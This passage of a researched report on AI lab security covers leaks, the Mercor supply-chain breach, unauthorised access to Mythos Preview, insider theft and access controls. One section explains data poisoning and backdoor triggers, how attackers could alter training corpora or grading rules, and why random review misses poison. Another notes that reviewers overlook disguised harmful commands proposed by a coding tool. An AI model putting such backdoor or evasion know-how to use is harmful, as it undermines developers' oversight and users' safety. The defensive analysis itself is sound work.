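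Most of the files seem to have been leftover images and logos, but they also included plans for a private retreat for European chief executives and a draft announcement of Mythos that described it as Anthropic's most capable model so far. Quartz credited Nolan, a reporter at Fortune, with finding the data. Anthropic closed public access on the day Fortune contacted it, but it is unclear when the exposure began.

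Anthropic blamed human error and said that the files did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. By that account, neither model weights nor training data were accessible. The draft could still have helped a thief by showing that Anthropic had a new model worth stealing.

Five days later, Anthropic released an update to its programming tool, Claude Code, on npm, a public registry of software packages. The package included a source map, a debugging file that connects the compact code in a release to the original code. Security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the file and announced it on X.

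Accounts differ on where the original code was. cloudmagazin (2026) reported that the source map itself contained all of it, about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines, and also referred to an archive in a public bucket. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that the source map pointed to an archive of the code on Anthropic's cloud storage.

The length of this exposure is also uncertain. *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* (Miller, 2026) put it at about three hours, but that figure may belong to a separate attack that day, when a different npm package contained hackers' malicious code for about three hours.

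The leaked code remained available after the file was removed. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a copy on GitHub had over 82,000 forks (copies made by other users), and that criminals were using fake versions of the code to spread malware. Takedown notices removed more than 8,100 copies from GitHub, according to cloudmagazin, but others remained on decentralised platforms. A lab that accidentally published a weights file would have the same trouble removing every copy.

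The leak of source code for Anthropic's AI coding tool did not include model weights. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, thought it could still help skilled attackers by revealing how Anthropic's internal systems work. In Nolan (2026), *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, he suggested that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release checks. Anthropic denied this, and if it is right, those checks failed to catch the file.

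Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, gave a more specific explanation. According to ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*, he said that the release included a manual step and that the team had since improved the automation. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025, so any changes Anthropic made after that leak did not prevent this one.

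### Which defences would have worked

Telling staff to be careful has limited value when they make thousands of small decisions. If a lab's employees create 6,000 sharing links a year and get one in 10,000 badly wrong, the chance of at least one bad link that year is 1 − 0.9999^6000, or about 45 percent. Training that halves the error rate lowers the chance to 26 percent. A central setting that makes such links impossible would lower it much further.

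The table applies four common defences to the cases. The answers are judgements based on the public accounts.

| Defence | Microsoft link | DeepSeek database | Anthropic drafts | Anthropic source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account-wide block on public access | No | No | Only if the website tool had one | At most partly |
| Short-lived, narrow tokens | Yes | No | No | No |
| Automatic scanning | Yes, if Microsoft had acted on the alert | Yes | Probably | Yes, before release |
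| Rules on where weights may be written | No | No | No | No |

An account-wide block overrides the settings on individual buckets, so an employee can't make one public by mistake. This is the remedy for an open bucket like the one at 302.ai. It might not have stopped the Microsoft link, because the storage account was private and the link itself granted access. Wiz recommended switching off SAS links for each account, or preventing staff from fetching the master key that signs them.

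DeepSeek needed a password and a similar network rule that lets only internal machines reach a database. Anthropic's website tool needed to keep files private until someone chose to publish them. A block could have protected the source code archive in the bucket, but not any code inside the source map.

After its own exposure, Microsoft advised making SAS links valid for an hour or less, limiting them to the files and actions that people need, and having a plan for cancelling them. A one-hour link would have ended the exposure on the first day, but it would also have broken the download page, which had to work for years. Public files are better kept in a separate storage account that contains nothing private, as Wiz also recommended. Short-lived tokens suit employees and programs, which can request a new one whenever they need it. They also make old leaks harmless, since a token that expired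 in 2022 is useless to someone who finds it in 2026.

Scanners look for secrets in code and for services that are open to the internet. DeepSeek could have found its database by running the same kind of search as Wiz. Claude Code needed a check before release, in which a program compares the package against a list of permitted files and blocks publication if it finds anything extra. Scanning after publication only shortens an exposure, and people copied Anthropic's code within hours. Scanning also helps only if someone responds properly to the alerts, and Microsoft's alert was dismissed.

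A lab can also restrict where weights are stored. It approves a few locations, blocks programs from saving weights anywhere else and searches for stray copies, as in RAND's SL2. These rules are meant to ensure that if an employee exposes a storage bucket by mistake, it contains no weights. They would not have prevented any of the four cases, because none is known to have involved a lab's unreleased weights.

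### Could the same mistakes expose weights?

People who play down these incidents can point out that they happened in systems built to share things, such as websites and software releases, whereas model weights don't need to be public or leave the company. A lab can keep the weights in a few places, give very few people access and require a second person to approve each copy. Different staff, using different tools, usually run the public systems and the weight storage, so a mistake by the web team is weak evidence of how well the weights are guarded. At SL3, a leaked password should not be enough to get the weights out, because limits on outgoing data would still apply.

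For its *Exposure Report*, Wiz searched GitHub for leaked credentials belonging to companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies that includes Anthropic. The search covered places that ordinary scanners often miss, such as deleted copies of projects and employees' personal pages. Of the companies with a presence on GitHub, 65 percent had leaked credentials that Wiz verified.

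At one leading AI company, which Wiz did not name, a single token left in public gave access to about 1,000 private models. Other leaked keys belonging to its employees exposed the training data for many private models. Almost half of Wiz's warnings to companies failed to arrive or got no reply.

The Wiz study doesn't show that anyone could have downloaded a frontier model with a leaked key. Many companies on the Forbes list don't train frontier models, and an organisation with 1,000 models has probably made most of them by adapting smaller ones or running experiments. Wiz also sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the findings.

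Exposed data can also help an attacker break into other systems. Microsoft's backups contained passwords and keys, and DeepSeek's logs contained secret keys. A state that wants a lab's weights might use a key from an exposed log to reach a better-protected system.

The argument about stricter controls also assumes that they cover every copy of the weights. Labs make many checkpoints, and Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers sometimes still kept weights on laptops. An employee who copies a checkpoint to an ordinary bucket to save time removes it from those controls and puts it in the kind of storage where these mistakes happen.

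The claim is therefore fairly convincing for a lab's main copy of its weights, provided that the lab enforces the controls, but much less so for other copies that people make in the course of their work. In all four cases, outsiders (researchers and a journalist) reported the problem before the company fixed it, which suggests that companies can be slow to notice their own mistakes. Someone else who finds a stray checkpoint may prefer to keep it and say nothing.

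## Training data and the suppliers who hold it

A lab can keep its weights in a few approved places and let only a handful of people copy them. RAND suggests a limit of 20 people at SL3. Doing the same with a training corpus is much harder, because the corpus is usually larger and thousands of people help to make it, many of them at other companies. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people from outside vendors could use the platforms where Anthropic collected human feedback between May 2025 and April 2026.

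The vendors vetted these workers themselves, and Anthropic has acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them. RAND estimated that any attacker below OC4 would have at most a 20 percent chance of getting an agent hired at an average technology company, so the vendors may have been an easier way in.

Someone who writes or rates training examples sees only a tiny part of the corpus and could not steal much of it, but can alter it by adding examples or ratings. Altering a corpus can be worse than copying it, because a rival with a stolen copy still has to pay for training, while an altered corpus can change how the lab's own model behaves for everyone who uses it.

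### What a thief would learn

Most of the corpus, by size, is text from the public web. A rival that copied it would save some work but learn little from the text. It would learn more from the lab's choices, such as which websites to keep, how to filter them and how much of each kind of text to use. A state that wanted to plant harmful documents in the corpus could use the same information to decide where to publish them.

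The expensive data comes later in training, when labs pay specialists such as doctors and lawyers to write example questions and answers. A rival that stole these examples could train its own model on them straight away, and could also see which skills the lab is trying to improve. A state might look especially for examples on hacking or biology.

Specialists also write grading rules, which list what a good answer should contain. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A rival could apply stolen rules to new questions, so the rules may be worth more than the examples despite being much smaller. A state could search the rules for gaps, such as dangerous requests that the model has not learned to refuse.

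User data can be valuable to a state for reasons other than building AI, because chats may contain trade secrets, medical details or an official's private questions. Data about a lab's staff carries a similar risk. In June 2026, after sensitive data was exposed, Meta paused a programme that recorded employees' mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). Keystrokes can include passwords, so a thief might use such data to break into other systems.

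### The Mercor breach

Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, recruits specialists to produce training data for AI labs. Its customers have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a single break-in could affect several competing labs.

The break-in of March 2026 began with software from other companies. LiteLLM is a free software library that connects programs to AI services, and its chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explained how attackers got hold of it:

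1. Attackers tampered with Trivy, a security scanner that many software companies use.
2. LiteLLM's automated release system ran the tampered scanner because nobody had fixed the system to a known, checked version. The passwords for publishing new releases were in the same environment, so the attackers could read them.
3. On 24 March, the attackers used those passwords to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The versions were available for about 40 minutes.

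The malicious versions collected passwords and keys, including keys for cloud services and databases, from the computers that installed them. Mercor's spokesperson told Nolan (*Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026) that the company was one of thousands affected. Security researchers linked the LiteLLM attack to a group called TeamPCP. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) dated the attack to 27 March, but LiteLLM's date is more likely to be right because it fits Mercor's timeline.

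According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to the people affected, the intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. (The notice describes LiteLLM as a code scanning tool, apparently confusing it with Trivy.) Exposure to a bad software package for 40 minutes led to about six days of access, although Mercor described its response as quick.

How much the intruder took is less certain. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have Mercor's data, but Nolan reported that it was unclear how the gang got it. The Record reported a claim of hundreds of gigabytes, while other outlets gave a figure of about four terabytes. The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, divided the larger figure into 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database and roughly 3 TB of interview videos and identity documents.

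If the larger figure is right, the intruder removed twice as much data as a trillion-parameter model's weights contain. That averages about 8 megabytes per second over six days, which might not stand out at a company that handles a lot of video.

By that breakdown, most of the data concerned Mercor and its contractors. The labs were more worried about a smaller amount of information on how they select data, instruct the people who label it and train their models. Wired reported that the breach may have exposed this information. Mercor (2026) announced in June that an investigation with outside specialists had found a "very limited" impact on customers' information, because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. It also said that the breach affected sensitive information about only a very limited subset of its nearly five million experts.

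Mercor has an interest in reassuring people, but it also says it gave each customer the findings relevant to them, so a false account would have been risky. The theft of personal data is well established, and some customer information was probably affected, but no one has publicly confirmed that the hackers got a lab's training methods. None of the accounts suggests that they got model weights, which a company like Mercor would not normally need.

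Meta stopped its work with Mercor soon after the breach and ended the relationship following a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. By early April Anthropic had not commented publicly on its exposure, and Google was reportedly still assessing its own.

In June, Mercor claimed that all frontier labs had increased their work with it in recent months, which seems to conflict with Meta's departure unless Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab. Contractors sued over their personal data, and Mercor denied the allegations. The breach did the company little visible financial harm. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that in July the company was discussing a valuation double its last one. Losing a major customer hurts a supplier,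 but one that keeps growing after a breach has less commercial reason to spend heavily on security.

### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release because of its hacking abilities. A small group in a private online forum started using the model the same day, and Bloomberg reported this two weeks later. The group backed up its story with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

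The group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reported that the group guessed where to find Mythos online from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models and from details in the Mercor breach. If this is true, tampering with a security scanner in March indirectly helped unauthorized users gain access to one of the world's most capable models in April. It would also mean that a "very limited" leak of customer information can still be useful to an intruder.

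The account given earlier of a few contractors obtaining an API key comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. That incident involved a somewhat different route, and the table compares the two accounts.

| | Press accounts, April 2026 | Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Members of a private forum, including one contractor | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
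| Way in | A contractor's credentials and a guess about the model's location | A flaw in a data collection platform that gave them an API key |
| Models | Mythos Preview and other Anthropic models | Mythos Preview and other Anthropic models |
| Access to Mythos Preview | From 7 April to about 21 April | About two weeks |
| Known extent | The vendor's environment | The vendor's environment |

These are very probably the same event. The model, month, length of access and type of vendor all match. Contractors who evaluate models often do so by rating answers for training, so the two descriptions of their work can both be true. The routes are also compatible if a contractor signed in to the platform with ordinary credentials, used the flaw to get a key and then guessed how to request Mythos.

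If there had been two events, the same model would have leaked through Anthropic's vendors twice in one fortnight. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, noted that Anthropic had revoked the access and reported no other access control concerns. The accounts still differ mainly in the number of contractors, possibly because information was incomplete in April.

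Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. But it learned about the incident from an outside tip, after the group had been using the model for about two weeks.

The group never had the weights, so it could no longer use the model once Anthropic cut off its access. Headlines about a "leaked" model can obscure this difference between unauthorised use and theft of the weights.

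Unauthorised use can still be harmful. In the vendor environment, Mythos Preview ran without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. An intruder can also save a model's answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker gets roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and those transcripts clearly improve another model's performance in areas such as coding or hacking, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

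Ten thousand transcripts of 20,000 tokens each would take up about 800 MB, or 0.04 percent of the size of 2 TB of weights. An alarm for very large transfers would probably miss them. The copied answers would pass on some of Mythos's skills, but only after the attacker trained another model on them.

### How few documents can poison a model

Data poisoning means adding or changing training data so that a model learns something its developer didn't intend. One possible result is a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so the model can pass ordinary tests.

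Earlier research usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the corpus, which would make large models safer. Even 0.1 percent of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens is 15 billion tokens, far more than most attackers could plant unnoticed.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, mixed with fixed numbers of poisoned documents. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the study jointly. In the main experiment, each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random text, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

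About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, while 100 did not work reliably. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. The number needed probably doesn't grow with model size because the trigger phrase hardly ever appears in normal text, so additional clean data does little to weaken the connection the model has learned. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage of training on a smaller set of chosen examples.

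The study gives good reason to doubt that the size of a corpus protects a model, but it doesn't show that 250 documents would compromise a frontier model. A trillion-parameter model is about 77 times larger than the largest one tested. Producing gibberish is also a simple behavior that is easy to notice once someone uses the trigger. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code may need more documents or fail altogether. Labs also train their models extensively after pretraining, which could weaken a backdoor.

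### What write access is worth to an attacker

An attacker who needs only a few hundred documents might not have to break into anything, because anyone can publish web pages and hope that a lab collects them. But the lab may never find the pages, or its filters may remove them as duplicates or low-quality text.

An attacker with write access to the stored corpus can add documents after the filters have run, and can also change the specialist examples and grading rules, which never appear on the web. Altering a single rule could affect every answer scored with it, so changing one line might do more damage than adding hundreds of documents. Once training ends, the attacker could restore the original file, leaving the lab to search a clean corpus for the cause.

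A supplier's worker could do something similar more slowly, without hacking anything. At 20 examples a day, submitting 250 would take 13 working days. The lab might reject them, though, and the same number may not work for examples used in later training.

Random checks are unlikely to find poisoned documents in the bulk text. Suppose 250 documents in a corpus of 15 billion are poisoned. Reviewers who read a million documents chosen at random have less than a 2 percent chance of seeing one. The same method works much better on a small collection. If 250 of 100,000 specialist examples are poisoned, reviewers who read 1,000 at random have about a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one. They would still have to recognise it, which is difficult if the attacker has written a plausible answer.

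The Next Web reported that Anthropic's automatic screening, which is meant to keep certain data out of training, had also failed repeatedly, and that some of the lab's evaluations had leaked into the training data. These were apparently accidents with material that Anthropic already knew about. An attacker's documents are harder to screen out when nobody knows what they contain.

### Protecting the corpus from changes

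A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a program calculates from a file's contents. If anyone changes even one letter, the program gets a different number. A lab can fingerprint each file when it arrives, store the fingerprints where the people who edit the corpus can't change them, and check every file again before training. At one gigabyte per second per processor, 100 processors could check a 60 TB corpus in ten minutes.

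Fingerprints can't reveal poison that was already in a file when it arrived. They also don't help if an attacker can replace both the file and its fingerprint. After the March attack, LiteLLM planned to sign its releases with a secret key, so that users could detect a fake release even if an attacker had stolen the publishing passwords. Data suppliers could sign their deliveries in the same way.

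There is clearer public evidence that these methods are used for software than for training data. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) included fingerprints for the releases it had checked. US and allied cybersecurity agencies recommended fingerprints and records of origin for training data in joint guidance in 2025, but that does not show that labs use them.

A record of origin shows where each document came from, when it arrived and which programs or people changed it. After the Mercor breach, a lab with good records could have set aside everything Mercor had delivered since 24 March and checked it before using it. Mercor reported that the intruder had downloaded data and did not mention any changes to it, but a careful customer would want to check for them. Without such records, the lab would have had to search the whole corpus or trust its supplier.

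Write-once storage prevents everyone, including administrators, from changing or deleting a file for a set period. Cloud companies already sell it, mostly for backups and financial records. A lab that used it for a corpus would have to save each cleaned version as a new set of files. Ten versions of a 60 TB corpus would take 600 TB, less than the example lab in the first section writes in checkpoints in a day. User data is harder to store this way because people may have a legal right to have it deleted. Public accounts of labs' storage do not establish that they use write-once storage for frontier corpora, so it is best treated as a recommendation.

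A lab can also split its work among suppliers so that none of them sees the whole plan. Anthropic uses several vendors, though not necessarily for this reason. Splitting limits what one breach can reveal but makes a breach more likely. If each supplier has a 5 percent chance of a breach in a year, a lab with five suppliers has about a 23 percent chance of at least one breach. Splitting may also make poisoning easier, because an attacker who needs to plant only a few hundred documents can target the supplier with the weakest security.

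Many of Mercor's customers already keep the work on their own platforms, and Mercor says this limited the damage. Such platforms also need protection. In the Mythos incident, a flaw in a data collection platform gave contractors a key to much more than their assigned tasks.

Suppliers say they use audits. After the breach, Mercor said it had audited the outside software it uses, begun replacing its keys regularly and arranged for independent researchers to keep testing its systems. These measures are sensible, but a supplier can improve its security and still be breached again. LiteLLM rebuilt its release system within a week of the March attack, but in October attackers compromised it again and published another version that stole credentials (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026, *LiteLLM release v1.107.0 Compromised*).

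Audits also have to look beyond the supplier. An auditor who examined only Mercor's systems in February 2026 would have missed the weakness in LiteLLM's release process, and one who also examined LiteLLM would still have had to ask about Trivy.

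## Insiders: who counts as one and what they can take

The contractors who misused Mythos Preview were insiders because they already had accounts with Anthropic's vendors, which gave them access that a hacker would have had to gain first. The term "insider" covers a lab's employees and contractors, the staff of its cloud providers, and customers or researchers who have received a copy of a model.

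Some insiders copy files for personal gain. Others copy files for someone who pays or threatens them, and may have been loyal when the lab hired them. Careless insiders expose data by mistake, like the Microsoft researchers who published a link to their whole storage account. An outsider with a stolen password isn't an insider, but their requests to the storage service look like an insider's.

A defence against one of these people may do nothing about another. Hardware keys stop most outsiders who have stolen a password, but a dishonest engineer can sign in with their own key. Training helps careless staff avoid mistakes but has little effect on thieves.

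### Which insiders Anthropic's defences cover

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes security meant to protect the weights of its most capable models from most non-state attackers and from "unsophisticated insiders". Anthropic's 2025 safety policy used the term "basic insider risk" for much the same group. Sophisticated insiders and states with advanced hacking abilities are out of scope.

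Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill. The term covers anyone who has persistent access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access to them. Taken literally, this includes a junior engineer who can request access but excludes a trained spy in the sales department who can't. Another passage in the same report lists sophisticated insiders and people with persistent access as separate groups, so the boundary isn't entirely clear.

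The size of the exclusion depends on which systems "process" weights. These could be only the storage servers and training clusters, which few people need to enter, or every machine that loads a model to answer questions, test it or study how it works. In the second case, the exclusion covers most of the research staff if most researchers can request time on such a machine. An outsider would need to know how many people can make that request to judge the protection.

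On either reading, the defences are meant to stop people who would first have to get past another barrier, and the people best placed to steal the weights are out of scope. Anthropic still has controls that apply to them. A second employee has to approve requests for access to weights, and people with privileged cloud accounts have to sign in again every hour. But Anthropic acknowledged that it would have to invest more in security to stop sophisticated insiders.

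### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented insider case at an AI company concerns Linwei Ding, whom Google hired in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the fullest account of what he did.

Ding's job gave him permission to read the documents he copied. From 21 May 2022, he pasted text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. By 2 May 2023, he had uploaded more than 1,000 files describing Google's custom AI chips, its GPU systems, a network card and the software that coordinates thousands of chips.

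Google already had many of the usual defences. It limited sensitive documents to staff who needed them, logged file transfers and ran a data loss prevention system, which monitors data leaving the network. It also compared where employees signed in with where they scanned their badges. According to the indictment, the Notes method helped Ding avoid immediate detection, probably because the new PDFs didn't look like Google's original files.

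Within a month of the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu was emailing Ding about becoming its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. Ding later spent almost five months in China, where he met investors on the company's behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, and he did not tell Google about his role in either company.

Google became suspicious because Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023, while he was in China again. By 8 December, a Google investigator had questioned him. Ding claimed he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He kept his network access for another three weeks. During December he also downloaded the earlier files to his own computer, booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned.

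On 29 December, Google learned that Ding had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. It cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, the first of which he had made 19 months before. Security footage showed that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this.

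Google's records therefore contained evidence of the uploads, but nobody found it until they had a reason to search. A search on 8 December, when Ding admitted to the later upload, would probably have found the earlier ones.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* reports that he stole more than 2,000 pages. His lawyers had argued that nothing showed he intended to use the documents for his start-up or for the Chinese government, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

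The judge, Vince Chhabria, partly agreed. Economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that a foreign government will benefit, and in August Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts for lack of evidence (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He upheld the theft convictions.

Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gave the fine as $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gave it as $25,000. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*,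 reported that the United States imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities tied to Ding. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that Ding was appealing his conviction at the time.

Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This should worry defenders, because the thief still went unnoticed for 19 months at a company with a large security team, and a trained spy would be unlikely to make the mistake of pitching to investors under their own name.

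The case is less informative about the safety of weights, because the seven categories of trade secrets in the indictment cover hardware and software designs, not weights. If each PDF were 5 MB, 1,000 of them would total 5 GB, or 0.25% of a 2 TB weights file. An employee can't paste a file that large into a notes app, so stealing weights would have required a different method.

### xAI's allegations against a former engineer

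In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers. Its main allegation was that Li uploaded confidential data to personal storage on 25 July, three days before he resigned, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*. He was planning to join OpenAI. xAI accused him of taking its "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), and alleged that he had admitted to stealing trade secrets.

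Within a week, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for inspection. It also barred him from generative AI work at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that its information was gone. The order was meant to protect xAI until a further hearing. It did not decide whether Li had stolen anything, and the claims against him remain allegations.

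xAI also sued OpenAI for encouraging the theft, and lost. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in June 2026 without letting xAI amend it again, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported. She reasoned that asking job candidates about their past work is a routine part of hiring. A researcher who changes jobs can therefore take a good deal of know-how along without stealing any files.

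The suit against Li, like the Ding case, is about a lab's technology and code. If the allegation is true, it shows how much harm an employee can do in the last days of a job, when they know they are leaving and the lab doesn't.

### Leaks by people who had permission

People with authorised access have spread weights at least twice. In one case, in February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them.

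In January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French lab Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it.

These cases are better described as leaks than thefts, because both companies had sent the weights out themselves and the people responsible broke the terms of their access without needing to defeat any defence. Neither case was a theft if the word means taking files from a lab's protected systems. If it means obtaining weights without the owner's consent, then everyone who downloaded LLaMA from 4chan without Meta's approval took part in a theft.

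The distinction between a leak and a theft matters less to a defender, because a leaked file works just as well as a stolen one. Both companies had made outsiders into insiders by sending them the files, and depended on the honesty and security of every recipient. Mistral had put a watermark, a hidden identifying mark, in its copy. Using a different mark for each customer can help a lab find out who leaked a model, but the lab still can't get the model back.

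Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stated in the second *International AI Safety Report* that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. This is true only if the LLaMA and Mistral cases count as leaks rather than thefts. On that basis, it still seems true in early December 2026, because no confirmed theft of a frontier lab's weights has become public since.

### How much the silence proves

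A theft becomes public only if someone notices it and then discloses it. Google took 19 months to find uploads that its own records could reveal, and RAND warns of attackers who go unnoticed for years.

A lab that discovers a theft may keep quiet to protect its reputation or share price, or because the government asks it to. The law only partly prevents this. California's SB 53 doesn't require a lab to report stolen weights if nobody is hurt. The EU's code of practice asks companies to report stolen weights to the AI Office, which doesn't have to tell the public. US securities rules require listed companies to disclose cyber incidents that would matter to investors, and Anthropic went public in November 2026, but the government can delay a disclosure for national security reasons.

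A year without a publicly reported theft is weak evidence that none took place. If labs notice 30 percent of thefts within a year and disclose half of those, only 15 percent become public. Someone who initially put the chance of a theft at 20 percent should then lower it only to about 17.5 percent after a year without news. These figures are invented, but the conclusion changes little unless labs detect and disclose most thefts.

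A lack of public reports is better evidence against theft by some groups than by others. The LLaMA leak became public within days because whoever posted the model wanted people to have it, and an activist or a boastful criminal would probably behave similarly. A state would have good reason to run a stolen model in secret. A rival company could train the model further and release it under another name, and the victim might struggle to prove where it came from. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* raises this difficulty for stolen files and methods in general, because it is hard to show that any particular file or method influenced a frontier model.

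The lack of confirmed thefts therefore makes it unlikely that frontier weights are circulating widely among criminals. It is weak evidence about states.

### How a lab controls access

Suppose a researcher wants to run a debugging tool on an unreleased checkpoint. In a well-protected lab, the request might go through these steps:

1. The system checks that the researcher is on a short list of people who may ask for access.
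2. The researcher names the checkpoint, the reason and the time needed.
3. A second authorised person, preferably from another team, reads the request and approves it. This is two-party approval.
4. The system issues an access token that can only read this checkpoint and expires after an hour.
5. The system records everything the researcher does in a log that neither the researcher nor the approver can change.
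6. A security analyst, or a program, compares the log with the stated reason.

Separation of duties means that no single person controls the whole process. For example, the team that sets permissions can't read the weights, and a different team manages the logs. Vetting starts at hiring, when the lab checks each person's identity, work history and outside interests, and ideally continues throughout their employment.

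The table estimates what each control costs and how two insiders who work together could get around it.

| Control | Cost in research speed | How two insiders could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | High for those left out, who have to use restricted tools or ask a colleague | Both are on the list |
| Time-limited access | Low for short tasks, higher for jobs that run for days | They copy the file before the token expires, or renew it |
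| Two-party approval | Moderate, mostly from waiting | One asks and the other approves |
| Separation of duties | Moderate, because simple changes involve several teams | They work in the two teams that have to cooperate |
| Vetting | Low in daily work, but can delay hiring by weeks or months | Both pass, or someone recruits them later |
| Logging | Very low for researchers, but costly in analysts' time | One of them manages the logs or handles the alerts |

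The amount of staff time two-party approval takes depends on how often people need it. If 200 researchers each make two requests a day and an approver spends five minutes on each, approvals take about 33 hours of staff time a day, roughly the work of four people. Researchers also lose time while they wait. A lab can reduce both the approval work and the waiting by requiring approval only for work that people can't do through restricted tools.

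Two-party approval works much better when few people have access. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would steal weights if given the chance, and such employees are distributed at random. A group of 1,000 people with access has a 63 percent chance of including at least one thief and a 26 percent chance of including at least two. In a group of 20, RAND's SL3 limit for copying weights, those chances fall to 2 percent and about 0.02 percent. If a theft needs two people, the chance of having at least two thieves matters more.

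In practice the risk is higher, because dishonest insiders aren't distributed at random. A state that has recruited one employee can look for a second, perhaps with the first one's help. A lab can make this harder by having the system choose the approver at random, so that a thief can't pick an accomplice. It can also require more people for the most dangerous actions, as RAND's SL3 benchmark does for full copies of the weights.

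The second person doesn't have to be dishonest. Ding's colleague scanned Ding's badge because Ding had asked, and nothing in the indictment suggests the colleague knew about the theft. An approver might also let a request through because a colleague asked.

Boredom can also weaken review. Anthropic reported that its staff's review of commands proposed by its coding tool seems weak even against simple attempts to disguise a harmful command. It thought this was probably because almost every command is harmless, so people stop looking carefully. People who approve 50 ordinary requests for access to weights a day could easily develop the same habit. Fewer requests, with a clear reason attached to each, would give them a better chance of noticing a strange one.

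If two insiders cooperate, the main remaining protections are vetting, logging, and limits on how much data can leave the network. Neither vetting nor logging is reliable on its own. Anthropic's list of controls includes a central security log with automatic detection of unusual activity, which could shorten a delay like Google's. But the detection may not flag a researcher who copies weights as part of the job.

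### Spies, vetting and nationality

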